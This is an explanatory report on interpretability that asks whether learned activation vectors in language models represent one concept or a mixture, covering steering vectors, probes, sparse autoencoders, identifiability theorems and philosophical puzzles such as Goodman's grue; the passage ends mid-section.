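# Pure Concepts and Mixtures: Whether a Learned Vector Stands for One Concept or Several, and Whether the Model Can Tell

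## Activations, learned vectors and the question

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, extract vectors from these numbers and give them names like "formality", "honesty" or "Einstein". Adding the "formality" vector to the internal state tends to make the model's writing more formal. Measuring how far an internal state points along the same vector gives an estimate of how formal the text is.

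Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. A vector labelled "formality" might stand for a single concept, or for a mixture of long words, politeness and an absence of jokes, which tend to occur together. This report asks whether a learned vector stands for one concept or several, and whether that difference exists for the network or only for the people describing it.

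### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A list of *d* numbers specifies a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so an activation is a vector. In Gemma3-27B, the Google model that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines, these vectors have 5,376 dimensions.

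Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the network looks up for that token on entry. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and of an MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation at layer $\ell$ is

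$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k).$$

A downstream reader is any later part of the network that takes this total as input. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total until another layer subtracts it. Because layers already work by adding vectors, it is less surprising that researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding one from outside. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour.

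### Where learned vectors come from

A learned vector here means any vector in activation space that a procedure has extracted and someone has labelled. Three procedures produce most of them.

The simplest is the difference of means. Collect texts that express a concept and texts that express its opposite, run both sets through the network, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A_+|}\sum_{a \in A_+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_-|}\sum_{a \in A_-} a,$$

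where $A_+$ and $A_-$ are the two sets of activations. Whatever the sets have in common on average cancels out. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts and opposites, including formality and casualness. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in matched versions meant to differ only in the target concept, at about 48 cents a pair. Vectors from separate halves of the stories came out almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). The vectors also worked for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. At the best settings, an AI judge's combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2.

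The recipe is repeatable and has an effect, but that doesn't mean the label determines the vector. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that the same concept can yield a different direction when it is paired with a different opposite. For example, "honesty" minus "deception" may not match "honesty" minus "evasiveness". They therefore treat the pair, rather than the single word, as the unit.

For single words, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a simpler method. It takes the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about", followed by the word, and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated common nouns. A vector for "Einstein" would be whatever the network computes for Einstein but not for nouns in general, which could include many things, such as physics, fame, Germany and hair.

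A linear probe is a small classifier. It takes an activation $a$ and computes the probability that a concept is present,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the activation, so researchers often use it as the concept's direction.

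The probe's weights $w$ and the difference of means $v$ often point in different directions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds the concept (+1 or −1) plus some random noise, while the second coordinate holds only the same noise. Averaging removes the noise, so the difference of means is (2, 0). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers the concept exactly, so its weights point along (1, −1). The probe needs the second coordinate to cancel the noise, even though that coordinate alone carries no information about the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern.

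The gap is large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes across two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes' patterns nearly coincided with the differences of means (median cosine 0.99), but the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Both vectors are useful, since the weights are good for reading the concept off an activation and the pattern shows how activations move when the concept changes. But because they share a label and point in such different directions, a phrase like "the formality vector" can be ambiguous.

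A difference of means and a probe both start from a label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as weighted sums:

$$a \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b.$$

The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary, which usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. An encoder computes the coefficients $z_i$ from the activation, while the offset $b$ is the same for every input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so most coefficients are zero for any given input. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which an atom has its largest coefficients and proposes a label for what they share.

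### Two hypotheses

These methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found at least three interpretations of this hypothesis in the literature. One is that each concept has its own one-dimensional subspace, another is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and a third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others.

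The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. It worked when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, because they then seldom interfered with each other.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that linear directions describe some concepts in large models well, but that there is substantial evidence against the stronger claim that every concept is best represented this way. They consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

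Suppose, though, that the linear picture is roughly right, and an activation is a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ of feature directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$. Then the difference of means is

$$v = \sum_i (\bar{\alpha}_i^{+} - \bar{\alpha}_i^{-})\, \phi_i,$$

where the bars stand for average strengths in the two sets of texts. Every feature whose average strength differs between the sets ends up in $v$, whether or not the researcher wanted it there. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) takes this as its starting assumption: the difference vector is itself a linear combination of several concept directions.

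Steering experiments show signs of this mixing. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which steering with a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and ask whether an ordinary steering vector is a composite whose parts could be separated. From here on, a pure vector is a learned vector that stands for one concept, and a mixed vector is a linear combination of vectors that stand for different concepts. The word "one" in the definition of "pure" can apply to two different things.

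### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, such as an internal state, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research needs this distinction because researchers use the common term "feature" for both.

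*Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, uses "feature" in two senses. Elhage and colleagues begin with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for a specific visual feature, "such as the color red", which is something in the picture. When they later define the term, the working definition they have in mind is "neurons in sufficiently large models", which makes a feature something in the network. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected several such shifts in meaning from the best-known papers in the field.

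The ambiguity is usually harmless, but it causes trouble when we ask whether there is one feature or two. A single neuron is one vehicle but can have arbitrarily complicated content, and a simple content such as "red" can have a vehicle spread over a thousand neurons. More recent definitions tend to treat a feature as the vehicle, but they differ on what else it needs. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on that concept's expression. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define it simply as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a further empirical question.

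### Four objects in a plane

A small example will help to keep all this apart. It adapts the coloured shapes in Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, who took them from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Imagine a network whose activations have only two coordinates. The first holds colour, with red at +1 and blue at −1. The second holds shape, with square at +1 and circle at −1. The network sees four objects:

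| Object | Activation |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) |

The average of the red objects is (1, 0) and the average of the blue ones is (−1, 0), so the difference of means for "red" is (2, 0), which lies along the colour axis and looks like a pure vector. For the label "red square", we compare that object, at (1, 1), with the other three, whose average is (−1/3, −1/3). The difference is (4/3, 4/3), which points along (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) also does well, since it gives 2 for the red square and 0 or less for the others. Both methods return a direction for "red square" just as they do for "red", and nothing in the result shows that "red square" is a compound.

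A vector labelled "red" may not lie along the colour axis. Suppose that three quarters of the red objects in the researcher's data are squares and three quarters of the blue ones are circles. The averages become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so the difference of means for "red" is (2, 1), which contains half as much squareness as redness. Probes can also pick up such correlations. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French trained on data in which French text is disproportionately about men.

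With the balanced data, (1, 1) can be read as one concept or two. It equals (1, 0) + (0, 1), or red plus square, which suggests two. But it is also a single vector with a single name, and it would have only one non-zero coordinate if the axes were rotated by 45 degrees. The same ambiguity applies to (1, 0), which looks like plain red but equals half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), or half a red square plus half a red circle.

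### Three questions

The question of whether (1, 1) is one thing or two runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Does the vector have a unique decomposition?
2. Is the concept it is labelled with simple?
3. Does the network treat the vector as one thing or as several?

Whether a vector has a unique decomposition depends on both the algebra and what the evidence can rule out. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only permitted parts, (1, 1) has exactly one decomposition, but the choice of those parts needs justification. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available evidence fixes it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling. A successful SAE supplies a sparse set of parts that rebuilds the activations well, but as Joshi and colleagues argue, this doesn't show that the set is the only one.

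Simplicity is a property of a concept's content. We can ask whether "red square" is made up of "red" and "square" without referring to a network, and the answer may depend on what we take a concept to be.

How the network treats the vector depends on what later parts of the network compute from it. Suppose only one neuron reads from the plane, and it computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), where *x* and *y* are the two coordinates. It outputs 1 for the red square and 0 for the other three objects. Nothing later in this network responds to colour or shape separately, so there is a good sense in which the network treats (1, 1) as one thing, even though the label names two properties. Suppose instead that two neurons read from the plane. One computes max(0, *x*) and controls what the network outputs about colour, and the other computes max(0, *y*) and controls what it outputs about shape. This network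 treats the same vector as two things, although the label and the list of sums that equal (1, 1) are the same as before.

Conversely, a compound concept can have its own neuron while a simple concept has a mixed vector. This happens in another code Olah discusses, which has a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. With four objects, the red square is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the red circle is (0, 1, 0, 0). A linear probe can still detect red using the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), the sum of the red-square and red-circle directions, but Olah does not think that such a network has a "red" feature.

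## Why a vector has no unique decomposition

Suppose we rotate the axes of the colour and shape example by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The four objects stay where they are but get new coordinates:

| Object | Colour and shape axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (0, √2) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, −√2) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) |

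In the new coordinates, the red square is (√2, 0) and plain red is (1/√2, 1/√2). If *u* is the first new coordinate, the neuron that computed max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) now computes max(0, √2*u* − 1), and its output for each object is unchanged. So we can't tell whether a vector is pure by counting its non-zero coordinates, because the count depends on the axes.

### Any basis will do

The same goes for any change of basis. Write an activation as $a = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions we treat as basic and $z$ lists how much of each one the activation contains. For any invertible matrix $T$,

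$$a = Dz = (DT^{-1})(Tz).$$

The right-hand side is the same activation written as a sum of different directions in different amounts. Any non-zero vector can be a member of a basis, so every non-zero learned vector is a single part in some basis. All of its coordinates are non-zero in some other basis.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that measuring a concept involves the same freedom. If the value of a concept is the inner product $c \cdot z$, then $(Tc) \cdot (T^{-\top}z)$ is the same number for every invertible $T$. They conclude that this ambiguity is unavoidable when we can't observe $z$ directly. The ambiguity therefore also applies to language models, where we can observe $a$ but not $z$.

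With a basis, at least the amounts are unique once we have chosen the directions. That stops being true in an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than dimensions. Suppose our dictionary contains red (1, 0), square (0, 1) and a third atom, red-square (1, 1). Then for any number *t*,

$$(1,1) = t\,(1,1) + (1-t)\,(1,0) + (1-t)\,(0,1).$$

Setting *t* to 1 gives one part, 0 gives two, and ½ gives three. In general, a dictionary of *m* atoms in *d* dimensions has at least *m* − *d* independent combinations of atoms that add up to zero, and we can add any of these to a decomposition without changing the vector. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations, so each dictionary has at least 3,328 such combinations.

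One might prefer the decomposition with the fewest atoms. That settles the case of (1, 1), but it doesn't always help. Add a fourth atom, (1, −1), and consider the vector (2, 1):

$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,0) + (1,1) = \tfrac{3}{2}(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1).$$

All three decompositions use two atoms, and no single atom is enough. Nelson and colleagues prove a version of this non-uniqueness for SAEs. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. This doesn't show that every trained dictionary has this property, but it means people can agree on the dictionary and still disagree about what an activation contains.

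### Perpendicular directions with different variances

We have to assume something more to get a unique decomposition. Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the basic directions are perpendicular and that activations vary by a different amount along each. It finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are all different, the directions are unique up to sign.

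Suppose the network codes colour as ±2 and shape as ±1, and that the four objects are equally common. The variance is 4 along the colour axis and 1 along the shape axis, so PCA returns those two axes. In the original code, where both are ±1, the variance is 1 in every direction, so PCA cannot single out the colour and shape axes. Szwagier and Pennec (2023) describe this problem in *The curse of isotropy*. When they drew 25 samples from a round, two-dimensional Gaussian, the directions of the principal components varied widely.

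Measured variances are never exactly equal, but nearly equal variances can still cause trouble. With 1,000 samples, Szwagier and Pennec recommend treating two neighbouring variances as equal if they differ by less than 21% of the larger one. All but one of the classical datasets they checked had at least one such pair. The threshold shrinks as the sample grows, and researchers can collect millions of activations from a language model, so near-equal variances are probably not the biggest obstacle for interpretability.

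The requirement that directions be perpendicular is harder to satisfy. Suppose again that three quarters of the red objects are squares and three quarters of the blue ones are circles. The variance is now 1.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so PCA gives a unique answer, with one axis running from blue circle to red square. But this answer depends on how common each kind of object is in the data. Barez and colleagues note that features in real networks tend to correlate and overlap, and that PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection. PCA also can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so it can't be a complete account if superposition is real.

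### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows directions that aren't perpendicular. It assumes that the amounts in $z$, called sources, are statistically independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the others. It also assumes that at most one source follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). By a classical theorem, if there are also as many sources as dimensions and the mixing is invertible, the sources are unique up to order and scale.

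The balanced set of four objects shows why this works. Colour and shape are independent, since a red object is as likely to be a square as a circle. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is ±√2, the other is 0. ICA can therefore recover colour and shape from this set, even though PCA could not determine the axes.

This fails for Gaussian sources. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance have a joint density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the axes by any angle gives new coordinates that are also independent Gaussians, so independence can't identify the original axes.

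ICA also fails when the sources depend on each other, as they often do in language. If three quarters of the red objects are squares, colour and shape are not independent, and no other pair of axes gives independent coordinates either. Standard versions of ICA make their outputs uncorrelated, so they can't return both colour and shape. Dividing the error evenly between the two tilts the "red" vector 15 degrees towards "square".

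Barez and colleagues report that early attempts to apply ICA to network activations were no more interpretable than SAEs, although more recent work has made ICA perform about as well. *ICA Lens* (2026) tries to revive the method for language models with a more stable fitting procedure. Still, classical ICA finds at most as many sources as there are dimensions, and superposition would require more.

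### Few atoms at a time

Sparse coding allows more atoms than dimensions, but it assumes that each activation uses only a few atoms. A list of amounts is *k*-sparse if at most *k* of its entries are non-zero. The dictionary $A$ must satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different *k*-sparse lists never produce the same activation. This condition holds exactly when every set of 2*k* atoms is linearly independent.

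Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a uniqueness theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose the activations are $a_i = Az_i$, where $A$ has *m* atoms and satisfies the spark condition, and the $z_i$ are *k*-sparse. Suppose also that there are enough samples, with sufficiently varied amounts, for every combination of *k* atoms. Then if another dictionary $B$ of the same size rebuilds every sample exactly as $a_i = Bb_i$ with *k*-sparse $b_i$,

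$$A = BPD \quad\text{and}\quad b_i = PDz_i,$$

where $P$ only reorders the atoms and $D$ only rescales them.

The reason is easiest to see when *k* is 1. Every activation is then a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of an atom. When *k* is 2, the samples that use the same pair of atoms fill a plane, and you can find an atom where two of these planes meet.

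Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition can't hold for *k* = 2, and the vector (2, 1) had several two-atom decompositions. In a space of 768 dimensions, sets of 80 atoms can be linearly independent, but they can still be close to dependent. Two different sparse decompositions can then both match the vector to within a small reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues think that strongly overlapping directions are probably unavoidable in large language models.

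The theorem also requires a lot of data. Hillar and Sommer show that $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples are enough when the amounts are drawn at random. For 4,096 atoms with 40 in use at a time, that is about 10⁹⁸ samples, far more than the number of physical atoms in the observable universe. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, so SAEs might do well with far fewer samples, but the theorem in this form doesn't cover them.

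There is a more basic problem, which the balanced set of four objects brings out. Each object is a positive or negative multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), and no other pair of atoms has this property. So the data satisfy the conditions of the sparse coding theorem with *k* = 1, and the unique answer is the rotated axes. They also satisfy the conditions of the ICA theorem, whose unique answer is colour and shape. Here is what each method returns on the three versions of the data:

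| Data | PCA | ICA | Sparse coding, one atom per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, equal strengths | No preferred axes | Colour and shape | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Balanced, colour twice as strong | Colour and shape | Colour and shape | (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
| Red objects mostly square, blue ones mostly round | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | No exact solution | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |

In the top row, independence and sparsity are both true of the same four points, and yet they lead to different decompositions. (Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so they would need four atoms here, one for each object.)

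### Identifiability theorems for SAEs

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that SAEs can have unique solutions. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an SAE can fully recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input contains more than one of them. The proof that this solution is unique also requires the SAE to have exactly as many atoms as there are features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input and doesn't require the total number of features to be known in advance. It assumes that the number of features in each input is capped and that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and it identifies the smallest set of features that fits.

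Nelson and colleagues ask for something weaker than recovering the true features, namely that two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution end up with nearly the same atoms and coefficients, apart from order and sign. They prove this under four conditions:

- The SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- The atoms that are active in any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
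- No two atoms always occur together.
- The amounts vary enough within each combination of atoms.

The condition on co-occurrence is necessary because no amount of data could separate two concepts that always appeared together in fixed proportions.

Artificial data can realistically meet these conditions. On activations that Nelson and colleagues generated from a known random dictionary, their best SAE activated almost the same atoms in every run, with an overlap of 0.997 out of 1. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design had an overlap of only 0.375, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the SAEs they compared. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of optimisation. Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the atoms are correct, since two runs can share a bias.

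Another option is to change the network so that it meets the theorem's conditions. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the atoms perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique decomposition. This makes the model easier to interpret, but we learn little from it about whether the original model's activations had unique decompositions.

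### Hidden concepts behind the text

These assumptions are all about the activations. Another approach is to assume that hidden concepts generate the text, and then work out what the activations of a model trained on that text must look like.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a context $x$ and the next token $y$ both come from a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic, tense and sentiment, which can depend on each other in any way. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final activation and $g(y)$ the output vector for token $y$. The model's probability for $y$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$. If the model predicts perfectly, then for any two tokens $y_i$ and $y_0$,

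$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big) = \log p(y_i \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x).$$

Given enough tokens, we can solve these equations for $f(x)$, so the activation is exactly a linear function of differences between next-token log-probabilities. The harder step is to get from tokens to concepts. Liu and colleagues show that, approximately,

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b,$$

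where the list in brackets has one entry for every possible combination of concept values, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. Besides perfect prediction, this needs four assumptions:

- **Diversity:** there are enough tokens with sufficiently different output vectors to solve the equations above.
- **Near-invertibility:** the text almost determines the concepts behind it.
- **Small variation:** swapping one of the chosen tokens for another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts.
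- **Coverage:** once the context is known, the log-probabilities of the concepts also differ little between those tokens.

Diversity is a mild assumption, but the others are more doubtful. A sarcastic sentence may not reveal the speaker's intent, which goes against near-invertibility. Small variation looks false for pairs like "king" and "queen", since the two words imply very different probabilities for the concept "female". But the theorem only needs small variation to hold for one suitable set of tokens, so such pairs don't refute it.

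Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem leaves $A$ unknown, so it identifies the concepts only up to a linear map. The list also has an entry for every combination of concepts. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, that is 2²⁷ entries, or about 134 million, while the activation has at most a few thousand dimensions. Nor does the list determine which concepts make up the combinations. We could describe the four objects by colour and shape, or by colour and whether the object is one of the two "matching" ones (red square and blue circle). Both descriptions give the same four combinations and the same four probabilities.

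Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive a version with a separate list of log-probabilities for each concept, so 27 yes-or-no concepts need only 54 entries. Their assumptions are similar, except that the context alone must now almost determine the concepts. They then use a method called ConCA to try to undo the mixing and recover each concept's log-probability. They acknowledge that this problem is ill-posed, because many different sets of concepts would produce the same activations. To narrow these down, they assume that only a few concepts apply to any given text. They impose this sparsity on probabilities rather than log-probabilities, because a log-probability of 0 means the concept is certainly present.

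ConCA was tested by comparing its components with the outputs of linear probes trained on 27 concepts. The best version reached average correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. This suggests that the theory is useful for designing methods. But the probe outputs are themselves estimates of the true concepts, and ConCA's advantage over SAEs was not statistically significant on 113 classification tasks with few training examples.

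The same linear ambiguity arises in theories of classifiers. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that a classifier with enough dimensions does best by representing the hidden variables up to a linear mixture. It also proves two ways to undo the mixture. The first requires non-negative activations, a preference for low activity, and exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, and it leaves each neuron representing one variable. The second requires sparse variables and the spark condition. In simulations, dictionary learning without labels recovered the hidden variables with a correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

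*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes causal minimality, which means that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the paper shows that each learned component corresponds to a single true variable. This guarantee no longer applies if the true model is more complicated than the data require.

Rajendran and colleagues use labelled data instead. They start with a large collection of data, for example images, and make further datasets by keeping only the items that fit a concept, such as dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, *n* + 2 such datasets are enough to identify *n* one-dimensional concepts up to order, scale and shift, however many other dimensions the images vary in. However, whoever filters the data has already decided which concepts to look for.

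### No unique answer, or none without an assumption

The arithmetic shows that a vector doesn't determine its parts by itself, but there may still be a fact about which parts it has. Similarly, a photograph of a car could show a real car far away or a toy car close up, and you can't tell which from the picture alone. The car still has a definite size, and if you find out how far away it was, you can work out the size from the picture. Likewise, a vector could have a correct decomposition that we can find only by making an assumption, and that assumption may be true.

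The comparison isn't perfect, because the car can't be at two distances at once, whereas the balanced set of objects was independent along one pair of axes and sparse along another. In that case, even after checking that an assumption is true, we would still need a reason to think that independence, or sparsity, is what makes something one concept rather than two.

Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process behind the data "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". They may be right about the process that generates text. However, a network also has weights we can examine, and its nonlinear parts may respond differently along some axes than along others. We can test assumptions about how those parts respond.

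## What makes a concept simple

Before testing whether a network treats a vector as one concept, we need some idea of what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept, but interpretability researchers have pointed out that it could also be a compound of all the breeds. "Greyhound" might therefore be simpler than "dog", or both might be simple.

We can define "greyhound" using "dog", or "dog" using breeds such as "greyhound". A greyhound is a dog that is lean, fast and so on, with the conditions joined by "and". A dog is a greyhound, a poodle, a terrier or another breed, with the breeds joined by "or". Neither definition is perfect, since the list of conditions is never quite complete and the list of breeds leaves out mongrels. But they suggest that which concept is simple depends on which concepts we start with.

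Many philosophers have thought that some concepts must be absolutely simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Leibniz argued that nobody could conceive of anything unless some terms were, though he never settled on which ones. G. E. Moore thought that "good" was simple and "horse" was complex. In this tradition, complex properties have simpler ones as parts. For example, being red and being square are parts of being both red and square.

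Unfortunately, logic also lets us split the simple properties. For any properties *F* and *G*,

$$F = (F \text{ or } G) \text{ and } (F \text{ or not } G).$$

Being red is therefore the conjunction of "red or square" and "red or not square". Similarly, the vector for plain red was half the vector for a red square plus half the vector for a red circle. "Red" could still be simple if it and this conjunction were different properties that necessarily apply to the same things. But a label based on the texts that activate an atom can't distinguish two such properties.

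### The parts of a chair

Ludwig Wittgenstein had once believed in absolutely simple objects, but in sections 46 to 48 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he concludes that we can't meaningfully ask which parts of a chair are simple in an absolute sense. They could be the bits of wood, the molecules or the atoms. We could say that a chessboard consists of 64 squares, or of two colours and a pattern. A square of a single colour could be simple, or it could consist of two rectangles, or of a colour and a shape.

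Wittgenstein's example of a length is the closest to our problem. A length of 2 cm could consist of two lengths of 1 cm, or of one of 3 cm and another of 1 cm measured in the opposite direction. He compares this to the composition of forces, which is vector addition. An engineer who wants to know whether a box will slide down a ramp splits its weight into a force along the ramp and a force perpendicular to it. On a steeper ramp, the right split of the same weight would be different, and neither split would give the weight's true parts.

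Wittgenstein thinks the question "Is this composite?" makes sense once we have settled what kind of complexity we mean. For a learned vector, we could settle it by choosing a dictionary, or by looking at what later components of the network compute from the vector. Wittgenstein's examples are all about how people use words, so they don't show that a network's weights leave the matter equally open. To extend his argument to a network, one would have to show that what those components compute doesn't single out one set of parts either.

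### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman made the dependence on vocabulary more precise in 1954. A thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before a time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Suppose *t* is midnight tonight. Every emerald observed so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. We expect emeralds first observed tomorrow to be green, but if they were grue, they would be blue.

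It is tempting to reply that "grue" is obviously a compound, because its definition mentions a time. Here is the truth table for things that are either green or blue, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

| Object | Green | Observed before *t* | Grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, observed before *t* | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Green, not observed before *t* | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue, observed before *t* | −1 | +1 | −1 |
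| Blue, not observed before *t* | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, but the "green" column is also the product of the other two. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*", so to them our word would be the one whose definition refers to a time.

The same problem affects the labels of learned vectors. If *t* is the moment when researchers stopped collecting texts, then "grue" fits everything they know about an atom as well as "green" does. They can rule out this label by collecting more texts, but a "grue" with a later *t* will fit the new texts too.

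### Minnesotan weather

David Miller used a similar trick in the 1970s against theories that measure how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness presents it with a toy example, in which the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. Two new words describe the same weather:

- **Minnesotan:** hot if and only if rainy.
- **Arizonan:** hot if and only if windy.

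Suppose that today is in fact hot, rainy and windy, which makes it hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. We can then count the mistakes in each possible forecast, using either the three old words or "hot" and the two new ones:

| Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Mistakes, old words | Mistakes, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
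| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 1 |

A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one mistake in the old words and three in the new ones. A forecast of cold, dry and still weather has three in the old words and one in the new ones. We can't dismiss the new words as compounds on logical grounds, because "rainy" can equally be defined as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" as "hot if and only if Arizonan".

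This is literally a change of basis. Write 0 for yes and 1 for no, and do arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} h \\ m \\ a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h \\ r \\ w \end{pmatrix},$$

where the letters stand for hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan, rainy and windy. The matrix is its own inverse, which is why the definitions look the same in both directions. Today's weather is (0, 0, 0), so the number of mistakes in a forecast is its number of non-zero coordinates. That is the same count that changed when we rotated the colour and shape axes.

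### Where the likeness to vectors breaks down

Activations are real numbers, which don't add modulo 2. If +1 means yes and −1 means no, "Minnesotan" is the product of "hot" and "rainy", and no weighted sum of the two equals it.

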